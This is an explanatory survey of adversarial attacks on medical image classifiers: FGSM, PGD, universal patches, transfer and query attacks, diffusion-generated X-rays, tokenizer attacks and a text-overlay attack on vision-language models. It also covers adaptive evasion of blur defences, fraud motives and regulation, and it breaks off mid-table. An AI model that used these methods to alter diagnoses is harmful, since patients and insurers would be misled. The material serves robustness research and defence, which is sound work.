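# Adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI and training with random image transformations

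## Diagnostic image classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A diagnostic image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a medical image and outputs a diagnosis from a fixed list. The image may be a chest X-ray, a slice of a CT scan, a photograph of a mole or a microscope picture of a blood smear. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, computed to make the classifier's output wrong and usually too faint for a person to notice. An image with the perturbation added is called an adversarial example. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, credit a 2018 paper by Paschali and colleagues with the first systematic test of these attacks on medical models, using images of skin lesions and brain scans. Researchers have since attacked models for most kinds of medical image.

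Some defences use random transformations, which are image changes such as rotation, blur, noise or a shift in contrast whose type or strength the software picks at random. Developers can apply them during training, alone or alongside adversarial examples, or to each new image once the model is in use. The protection they give depends mainly on how much the attacker is allowed to change the image and what the attacker knows, and papers often state both loosely.

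### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A greyscale X-ray at 224×224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 50,176 brightness values. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and software then rescales them, often to a range of 0 to 1. The classifier passes the rescaled values through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer outputs one number, called a class score, for each possible diagnosis.

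Scores can take any value, so a final function turns them into probabilities. When the diagnoses are mutually exclusive, this function is normally the softmax, which gives class i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the z's are the scores. A blood cell with a score of 2 for "parasitised" and 0 for "uninfected" gets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so its classifier usually gives each disease a separate probability, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for a single disease and tunes a separate threshold for each disease when the classifier covers fifteen. An attack on such a model only has to push a probability just across its threshold, because pushing it further doesn't change the recorded diagnosis.

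Training finds the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers in the layers, written together as θ. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For classification this is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In the blood-cell example the loss is 0.13 if the cell really does contain a parasite and 2.13 if it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The training program moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, takes the next batch of labelled images and repeats. Over a whole dataset the aim is

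min over θ of the average of L(f_θ(x), y),

where x is an image, y its correct label and f_θ the classifier.

### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

An attacker can run the same calculation on the other set of numbers. The weights now stay fixed, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and the steps go uphill. In the notation that Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, and most of the field use, the adversarial perturbation is

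δ* = the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is a grid of the same shape as the image, containing the amount added to each pixel. ‖δ‖ measures its overall size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the attacker may use. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Practical attacks approximate the solution, either with one step along the sign of the gradient (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or with many small steps (projected gradient descent, PGD). A model's resistance is therefore always measured against a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

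Dong and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example also requires the classifier's answer on x + δ to be wrong, which a large rise in loss does not guarantee. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) gives the example of an image of a malignant tumour altered so that the model outputs "benign". With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong answer.

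Adversarial perturbations differ from ordinary image noise because they are chosen to maximise the classifier's error. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) compare the worst case with the probability that the answer stays correct when δ is drawn at random from within the same limit. A classifier can score very well on this probability and still fail completely in the worst case, because random draws may almost never hit a harmful direction. Any defence that works by exposing a model to random changes must therefore also protect it against perturbations that random draws rarely produce.

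Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem tested worst-case perturbations on malaria classifiers in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (May 2026). They trained the classifiers on 27,558 microscope images of red blood cells, half of them containing the parasite. Their main model, compressed to fit on a phone-sized device, classified about 98% of unaltered test cells correctly. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, which is about eight of the 255 grey levels when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 0.00% on the cells that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Guessing would have scored about 50%, but the attack reversed every one of these answers, so infected cells were classified as uninfected and healthy ones as infected. Two other network designs failed in the same way.

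A model's stated confidence is not a reliable warning of an attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, a 2026 paper on models that describe images in words, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled a chest X-ray as lung opacity with high confidence. After the image was perturbed, the model labelled it as COVID-19, again with high confidence, and gave invented findings to support that answer.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

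Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. A limit of 4/255 in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than four grey levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit on this norm restricts the total change but lets the attacker distribute it across the image in any way.

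If every pixel of a 224×224 greyscale image shifts by exactly 4/255, or about 0.0157 on a 0-to-1 scale, the L2 length of the perturbation is √50,176 × 0.0157 = 224 × 0.0157, or about 3.5. Turning twelve pixels from black to white and leaving the rest alone gives nearly the same length, since √12 is about 3.46. An L2 limit of 3.5 and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 therefore allow quite different changes to an image, even though the first perturbation roughly reaches both limits.

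The conversion also depends on resolution, so an ε in the L2 norm is hard to interpret without the image size. Mouton and colleagues used the limit of 4/255 on images of 32×32 pixels, where the L2 length for one colour channel is 0.5. On a mammogram of 1024×1024 pixels, the same limit would give an L2 length of 16.

Differences in pixel scale complicate comparisons between attacks more than the choice of norm does. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested L-infinity limits from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible. Their pixels ran from −1 to 1, so a change of 4/255 is two grey levels instead of four. Many pipelines also normalise each image by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical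 AI*, describe their smallest attack, ε = 0.021, as a change of 2.1% of the intensity range. Their images had been normalised this way, and if the attack came after normalisation, the true change was nearer 0.5%, little more than one grey level. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition classifiers, does state its scale. FGSM at ε = 0.01 in normalised units cut one model's accuracy from 0.848 to 0.085. Mistaking that ε for a change of 0.01 on raw pixels would make the model look several times more robust than it is.

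Readers sometimes have to infer which norm a perturbation limit uses. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained with limits (ε) of 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, an L-infinity limit of 2 would not restrict the perturbation, so these are presumably L2 limits. An L2 perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over one of their 225×225 X-rays, would change each pixel by roughly two grey levels.

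These numbers are a proxy for whether a doctor would still give the same diagnosis, which is harder to measure. Pal and colleagues argue that a small pixel distance does not make an altered X-ray medically plausible, and they had clinicians assess the altered images. Their attack used an image generator and did not limit changes to a small norm. The clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the single-disease task but for only 73.8% in the task with many diseases. For the other 26.2%, it is hard to say that the classifier alone was at fault, because the clinicians had changed their reading too.

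### Attackers and accuracy figures

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Dong and colleagues use "black-box" only for attacks that query the model, and call attacks through a substitute "no-box". Hasan and colleagues and Curl and colleagues use "black-box" for substitute attacks as well, and this broader usage is more common.

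An attacker without access to the target model can be much less effective than a white-box attacker. When Hasan and colleagues computed perturbations on a different, simpler network and applied them to their main model's input images, the model still classified 81% of cells correctly at ε = 0.1, more than three times the limit at which the white-box attack had reduced accuracy to zero. Other transferred attacks can be far more damaging. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern on one model for tissue slides and added it to the images given to another. The second model's accuracy dropped from 97.23% to 25.52%.

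An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, which is separate from knowing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues put a blur filter in front of their models, and it largely cancelled the attack's noise pattern. They then recomputed the pattern with the filter included in the optimisation, to find changes that survive blurring, and accuracy fell sharply again on every model they tried. An ordinary white-box attack already more or less accounts for a defence that lies entirely in the weights, such as training on altered images. But when the defence is an extra step at the time of use, a test gives little evidence of robustness unless the attack includes that step.

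Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the same share under a stated attack and a stated ε:

(1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues calculate accuracy under attack over all N test images, while Hasan and colleagues exclude images the model misclassified before the attack, which slightly raises any accuracy above zero. High clean accuracy does not predict high accuracy under attack. In the *CAMEO* tests, the model with the best clean accuracy was the most fragile at small ε. Its accuracy fell to 0.085, compared with 0.272 for a model with lower clean accuracy.

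Distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those met in use, is a separate hazard that involves no attacker. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues list imaging equipment, patient demographics and scanning protocols as causes, and cite an analysis of 516 published studies in which fewer than 6% had tested their system on outside data. Distribution shift can reduce accuracy about as much as an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that a tissue classifier with 90.68% accuracy on clean images stayed correct about 40% of the time under random motion blur. Training with random transformations is a natural remedy because developers can imitate blurred or high-contrast images in advance. However, a gain in robustness to either distribution shift or computed perturbations is not evidence of a gain in robustness to the other.

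### Three uses of randomness

"Augmentation" usually means applying random transformations to training images, but some papers use the word differently. Gabriel and Yusuf use "augmentations" for changes they made to images after training had ended, while Pal and colleagues call a training set "augmented" because they had added adversarial examples to it.

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of images that keep their original labels. In one version that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested, the loss for each image is L(f(x), y) + λL(f(g(x)), y), where g alters the contrast and λ sets the weight of the altered copy. This loss has no term that models an attacker. Other recipes apply a random sequence of changes each time.

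Combining augmentation with adversarial training puts randomly transformed and adversarial images into the same loss. Adversarial training usually computes new adversarial examples against the current weights throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose a combined method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean, randomly transformed and attacked versions of an image.

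Test-time randomisation is applied after training. The software draws random transformations t₁ to t_K for each incoming image, classifies every transformed copy, and averages the outputs or takes a vote. Gabriel and Yusuf took a vote over five randomly flipped and shifted copies of each attacked X-ray. Accuracy on the 150 attacked test images rose from 61.3% to 72.7%, a gain of 17 correct answers, compared with 89.3% on clean images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska instead use randomness to detect attacks. They add faint noise to an image and flag it as attacked if the output changes by more than a set threshold. Both studies computed the attack without the random step, so neither tested its defence against an adaptive attacker.

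Data augmentation, whether used alone or combined with adversarial training, uses randomness only during training. The finished model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same image. A white-box attacker therefore has a single function to differentiate, and a tester who repeats the attack with the same settings gets the same adversarial accuracy. Test-time randomisation applies random transformations when the model is used, so the output for a given image varies unless the model averages over enough draws to remove nearly all the randomness. This is meant to protect the model because the attacker cannot know which transformation will be applied, and a gradient computed through one draw may point in the wrong direction for the next.

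Randomness at test time also changes what an attack's success rate means. If an adversarial example fools the model on 30% of draws, a single test would probably record a failure, but someone who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting the wrong diagnosis at least once. Averaging over more copies makes the answer more stable but takes longer. Hasan and colleagues estimate that using 100 noisy copies per image would increase their malaria model's running time from a tenth of a second to about ten seconds.

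## How attacks on medical images are computed and delivered

### One gradient step, then many

FGSM rests on a first-order approximation. Near an image x, the loss on a perturbed copy is roughly L(f(x), y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pixel i. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient: brighter where gᵢ is positive, darker where it is negative. The attack is therefore

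x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network to compute. The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 X-ray has a gradient of size 0.01 and ε is 4/255, the predicted rise is about 7.9, enough to turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. If each pixel's direction were chosen at random, the predicted change would average zero and its typical size would be about 0.035, which is 224 times smaller.

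The approximation fails when the gradient changes on the way, and over a full step of ε it often does. PGD therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Dong and colleagues write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(f(xᵗ), y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection that keeps the image within the limit. For the L-infinity norm the projection is simple clipping. A pixel that starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.0157 and α = 0.004, reaches 0.512 after three upward steps. A fourth would take it to 0.516, so the program sets it to 0.5157. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the pixel can come back down, which FGSM does not allow. Attackers often start from a random point within the limit, repeat the run several times and keep whichever result fools the model.

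Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02 against three classifiers, for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs (91.0% accuracy on clean images), collapsed lungs in chest X-rays (94.9%) and melanoma in skin images (87.6%). Under white-box attack, accuracy fell to 0% for all three, with an average confidence of 100% in the wrong answers. The classifiers had been trained with random rotations and flips, which evidently gave no protection against this attack.

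### Carlini-Wagner, universal perturbations and AutoAttack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack reverses the problem and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. "The answer must be wrong" is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over i≠y of zᵢ, −κ),

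where the z's are the class scores for the perturbed image. The penalty falls as the correct class loses its lead and stops falling once another class is ahead by κ. The attacker tries different values of c until the perturbation is as small as possible and still works. The result is a distance for each image instead of a pass or fail at one ε. Using scores instead of probabilities also avoids a weakness of cross-entropy: when a model gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient of the loss all but vanishes, and PGD has nothing to follow.

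All three attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image first. A universal perturbation is a single δ that maximises the average loss over a collection of images, and the attacker can add it to images outside that collection. To make a reusable perturbation, Finlayson and colleagues optimised a visible patch over many images, positions, rotations and sizes. The patch cut white-box accuracy below 1% on all three tasks. As a control, they pasted in an unaltered piece of the image that the model had most confidently assigned to the target class. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image explains little of the patch's effect.

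AutoAttack combines four attacks because any single one can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets several wrong classes in turn, using a ratio of score differences that stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third, FAB, searches for a minimum-size perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a model's gradients are misleading. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The standard set does not run unmodified on a benign-or-malignant classifier, because the targeted score ratio needs at least four classes.

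AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested their own sets of minimum-norm attacks on 13 defended models for ordinary photographs. The sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the models under the L-infinity norm and 12 under the L2 norm. The ranking of defences also depended on ε. When they moved ε away from its usual L2 value on one photograph benchmark, 17 defences shifted by at least five places. Medical papers that report adversarial accuracy at different values of ε may likewise rank different defences first.

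### Attacks without the model's weights

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the term strictly, for attacks that send no queries to the target while computing the perturbation. The attack works to the extent that both models respond to the same patterns. Finlayson and colleagues independently trained a second copy of each classifier, with the same architecture, and transferred PGD perturbations from it. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The shared architecture favoured the attacker, and the malaria classifier in the previous section lost far less accuracy when attacked through a much simpler network. But shared architectures may be common in medicine, because developers often start from one of a few public networks pretrained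 on photographs, which gives an attacker a fair chance of guessing the architecture.

The largest recent comparison, published by Curl and colleagues in April 2026, is hard to interpret. They tested transfer among four convolutional networks and, separately, among three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. They used four medical datasets, seven attacks and five values of ε, for a total of 3,500 combinations. Transferred attacks "succeeded" 72.0% to 82.4% of the time between convolutional networks and 91.1% to 93.4% of the time between transformers. Single attacks differed little, at 80.5% to 81.4%, while an attack that combined gradients from several substitutes reached 92.3%. On chest X-rays, however, transfers between convolutional networks succeeded only 52.8% of the time.

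These high success rates came from seven models whose weights were learned on photographs, with no further training on the medical tasks. The success rate counted every image misclassified after the perturbation. Without any attack, a model that guesses at random is wrong 89% of the time among nine tissue types, 86% among seven skin conditions, and 80% among five grades of retinal disease. The measured rates are close to these. For attacks transferred between convolutional networks, success rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the perturbation size ε grew sixteenfold. The paper takes this as evidence that success is independent of perturbation size, but a simpler explanation is that most of the answers were already wrong before the attack. The 2018 transfer results come from fewer models, but they are better evidence because those models had been trained on their tasks.

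The other black-box method is to query the target itself. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the output. Doing this pixel by pixel would take 50,176 queries for one gradient of a small greyscale X-ray. Practical methods need fewer queries, and *CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) names two of them. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates the gradient by averaging a limited number of random perturbations, giving more weight to those that raise the loss. SimBA tries one random direction at a time, adds or subtracts a small amount, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. A service that returns only a diagnosis reveals less per query, so the attacker needs more queries. Hundreds or thousands of nearly identical X-rays from one account would also be easy to notice if someone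 monitors the queries.

### Generated images and written instructions

Real attackers don't have to respect the limits on pixel changes that make attacks convenient to measure. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* used photographs of possible skin cancers to test three general-purpose models that answer questions about images. A single misleading word, placed on the image, in its metadata or in both, cut accuracy to nearly zero. The models still described the rest of the lesion much as before.

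The attack that Pal and colleagues published in August 2026 uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. The generator compresses a real X-ray into a smaller numerical form, adds noise to it, and then removes the noise guided by the text prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word with no fixed meaning. The classifier processes the reconstructed image, and the attack passes the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the generator to update only the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. Over many steps, the prompt comes to steer the generator towards an X-ray that looks like the original but gets a different diagnosis. This is a white-box attack because it needs the classifier's gradients. Pal and colleagues leave transfer to other models for future work.

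Pal and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and below that the model more often scores the healthy image higher. Under attack, AUROC for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) fell from 0.793 to 0.389 on one classifier, from 0.756 to 0.565 on a second and from 0.678 to 0.403 on a third. With fifteen disease labels, it fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. Blurring the images or compressing them as JPEGs raised AUROC by at most about 0.02.

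The paper also concludes that its attack is stronger than PGD, but the comparison is doubtful. PGD reduced the second classifier's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD reduced AUROC to 0.000 on three tasks. The paper's FGSM images from the same experiments had conspicuous noise, so a tiny ε does not explain PGD's weak result. More likely, the PGD baseline was badly set up. The study does establish the narrower but still important point that an attacker can fool these classifiers with images that contain no obvious noise to filter out.

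*CoRPA* departs further from the original image and needs no access to the classifier. Rafferty and colleagues changed the clinical findings in the written report that accompanied each X-ray, then used a diffusion model to generate a new X-ray from the altered text. They made 14,360 such images and tested seven classifiers. The average success rate was 80.1%, but it combines two kinds of altered report. When the report described the same disease by other signs, the rate was 47.3%. When it added findings of a second disease, the rate was 88.2%, and the classifier counted as correct only if it ranked those two diseases as its top two. These results are better evidence about distribution shift than about attackers, because an image that may really show another disease is not an adversarial example in the sense used so far. The classifiers also performed poorly on the real X-rays, so some of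 the failures behind the 47.3% rate would probably have happened without an attack.

### Attacks on image tokenizers

In many newer systems, a tokenizer converts the image into codes before another part makes the diagnosis. The tokenizer divides the image into regions, represents each by a vector and replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. The rest of the system may turn the codes back into an image and classify that (the reconstruction path), classify the codes directly (the token path), or give them to a language model that answers questions about the scan.

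In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (November 2026), Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. Their label-based attack is PGD with gradients computed through the tokenizer and the classifier that follows it. Their label-free attack uses only the tokenizer's public weights and pushes each vector to the boundary where its code changes and beyond. Pixel changes were limited to 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, or one grey level. The table gives mean AUROC over the three kinds of image.

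| Tokenizer | Path | No attack | Label-based attack | Label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | Reconstruction | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 |
| | Token | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | Reconstruction | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 |
| | Token | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 |
| | Token | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | Reconstruction | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 |
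| | Token | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

The label-based attack broke the reconstruction path on every tokenizer and moderately damaged the token path. The label-free attack most damaged the token path of MedITok, the only one of the four tokenizers trained on medical images. A developer who tested only one path with one attack could reach very different conclusions depending on which path and attack they chose.

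As a control, Loughzali and colleagues repeated the label-free attack but stopped rewarding further movement once a code had changed. On MedITok, this version changed 99.3% of the codes, slightly more than the full attack, yet the token path kept an AUROC of 0.868. The harm therefore depends much more on how far the vectors move than on how many codes change.

They also tried the attack on LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model with MedITok as its image encoder, at a limit of four grey levels. Only 1% of its answers stayed correct, compared with 98% under the control version. The model misclassified a healthy retina as having advanced diabetic eye disease and a malignant lesion as benign. The attacker needed neither the question nor the language model's weights. This part of the study used only 20 images from each dataset, but the small sample can't explain a fall from 98% to 1%.

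### Who could carry out an attack

Most of these experiments assume that somebody wants to fool the classifier. The best-known argument that somebody might, based on financial incentives, is in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*. In the United States, doctors and hospitals gain when an insurer approves a claim, while the insurer gains by refusing it. Many providers already shape their records to suit the insurers' software, for instance by billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion, while *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites estimates for 2019 from just over $100 billion to almost $400 billion.

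Finlayson and colleagues' main imaging example is an insurer that pays for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest clinic might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each image belonged to the right patient, the clinic would turn to perturbations, which change the diagnosis but leave the patient identifiable. Drug companies could have a similar motive if regulators let software measure tumours in clinical trials, since a small change to the post-treatment scans could make a drug look effective. In the 2018 paper, the same group pointed out that an insurer could also be the attacker, adding noise to mildly positive retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery.

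One objection, which Finlayson partly accepted, is that such people have simpler ways to cheat. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), about the idea of a doctor manipulating cancer diagnoses. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he called attacks on imaging systems explicitly hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. He also expected that many doctors who would never submit another patient's scan might be comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several. This is plausible, but it is a much better reason to expect those milder manipulations than to expect PGD. A computed perturbation is plain fraud, as the *Science* article says, and it takes more skill than swapping a file. It becomes attractive only where identity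 checks prevent the swap and no doctor examines the patient again.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the images and the model. A clinic that submits its own images fully controls the pixels but probably cannot see the insurer's model. It would have to use a transfer attack or learn from approvals and refusals, which arrive slowly and carry one bit of information each. A customer of a cloud diagnosis service can send as many images as the contract allows and read the outputs, but cannot reach other patients' scans. A hospital insider, such as an administrator of the image archive, may be able to alter stored scans and, if the software runs on the hospital's own machines, also copy the model, which would make a white-box attack possible.

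An outside intruder would need to get into the same archive or intercept images on their way to it. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) lists stolen passwords, phishing, USB drives and patients' discs among the ways in, and cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US health care during 2025. Intruders therefore do reach hospital networks, and one who can alter a scan can do more than fool the software. Loughzali and colleagues mention CT-GAN, a 2019 method that inserts or removes visible signs of disease in CT scans. Such a forgery may deceive the radiologist as well, so it is the better tool for changing a patient's treatment wherever a human reads the scan. An adversarial perturbation has the advantage only where software decides alone, or where the attacker wants the image to pass a later inspection.

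Delivery also has technical constraints that laboratory tests usually leave out. Saving an image rounds a perturbation computed in decimals to whole grey levels, so in an ordinary 8-bit file any change of less than half a level disappears. The software may then shrink the image before classifying it, so the attacker has to include that step in the computation. An attack at the camera doesn't require changing the file. Researchers who put transparent, patterned stickers on phone cameras fooled three skin-diagnosis apps, with success rates of 50% to 80% on melanoma images. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks, study finds*, the stickers gave users no visible warning and took no technical skill to apply. They would also defeat a safeguard proposed by Finlayson and colleagues, storing a digital fingerprint of each image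 at the moment of capture to reveal later changes, because the image is already altered when the fingerprint is made.

No such attack on a working clinic appears to be publicly documented. The *Science* article had found none in health care by 2019. In September 2026 Healthcare in Europe quoted Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. His statement also covers ordinary intrusions. Without known cases, any estimate of how likely adversarial attacks are is guesswork. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that does not compare its images with fingerprinted originals would have little chance of noticing a change of two grey levels.

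Regulators have begun to mention adversarial attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In the United States, a law in force since March 2023 requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit plans for finding and fixing security flaws, but it doesn't specifically mention adversarial inputs. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices does, under the name "model evasion", but it is not binding.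 None of these texts specifies a perturbation limit (ε), an attack that developers must test against, or a minimum accuracy under attack.

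## Why diagnostic classifiers are vulnerable

### Many small changes added together

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total, its score, into a probability. Suppose it reads a greyscale X-ray of 50,176 pixels and its weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring plus and minus signs. It gives a probability of disease of 0.73, which corresponds to a score of about 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by one grey level, 1/255, darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and together they lower it by

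50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97.

The score drops to about −0.97 and the probability to 0.27. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by only √50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.009, and leave the probability at 0.73.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, proposed that they are close enough to linear for small pixel changes to add up in the same way. Dong and colleagues still list this among the main explanations of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) reports a control experiment that supports it. The team computed perturbations on a substitute model, then shuffled the values among the pixels, which preserves the size of the perturbation but destroys its pattern. At a limit of about two and a half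 grey levels, intact FGSM perturbations cut the AUROC of retinal classifiers from 0.86 to 0.44, while shuffled ones cut it only to 0.85. Shuffled noise did much harm only at three times that limit, where it lowered AUROC to 0.73.

This arithmetic explains how a faint perturbation can have a large effect, but not why trained classifiers are so vulnerable. That depends on which features they use. Suppose a disease brightens 10,000 pixels by 50 grey levels and the classifier averages those pixels. An attack that changes each pixel by one level shifts the average by 2% of the difference between sick and healthy patients, which will rarely matter. If the classifier instead relies on a fine texture that differs between sick and healthy patients by only half a grey level per pixel, the same attack can reverse that difference.

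### Nonrobust features

Such a texture is a nonrobust feature, a pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. More exactly, a feature is a function that takes an image and returns a number correlated with a class c. It is robust if the number stays correlated with c after a worst-case perturbation within ε, and nonrobust if the number becomes correlated with a different class. A feature can therefore be robust at one ε and nonrobust at a larger one. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers of ordinary photographs depend on nonrobust features and traced adversarial examples to this dependence.

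In April 2026 Mouton and colleagues repeated the central experiment on medical images. They took five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical datasets, at 32×32 pixels, and trained an ordinary classifier for each. For every training image that this classifier got right, they picked a class at random and used 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 to make the classifier output that class. They put the altered images in a new training set, each labelled with its randomly chosen class. To a radiologist, the new set would look like the old one with the labels scrambled, and a healthy lung might be labelled "pneumonia". The label can now be predicted only from the faint pattern added by the attack, not from the visible anatomy.

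Mouton and colleagues then trained a second classifier from scratch on the scrambled set and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. If the added patterns were only quirks of the first classifier, the second should have scored at chance. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a classifier cannot beat chance by always guessing the most common diagnosis.

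The second classifier may have learned from faint but genuine signs of disease that the attack drew, though Mouton and colleagues found weak evidence against this. If it did learn this way, a larger ε should have raised accuracy, because it lets the attack change the image more. When they doubled ε to 8/255, accuracy rose slightly on some tasks and fell further on others.

The opposite experiment measured what a classifier loses without these features. It used adversarial training, with a loss called TRADES, to discourage reliance on anything that a perturbation of 4/255 could reverse. The resulting robust models had lower clean accuracy on every task, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. AutoAttack reduced the ordinary classifiers' accuracy to at most 0.04%. The table shows how the robust models did.

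| Task | Images | Robust model, no attack (%) | Robust model, AutoAttack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
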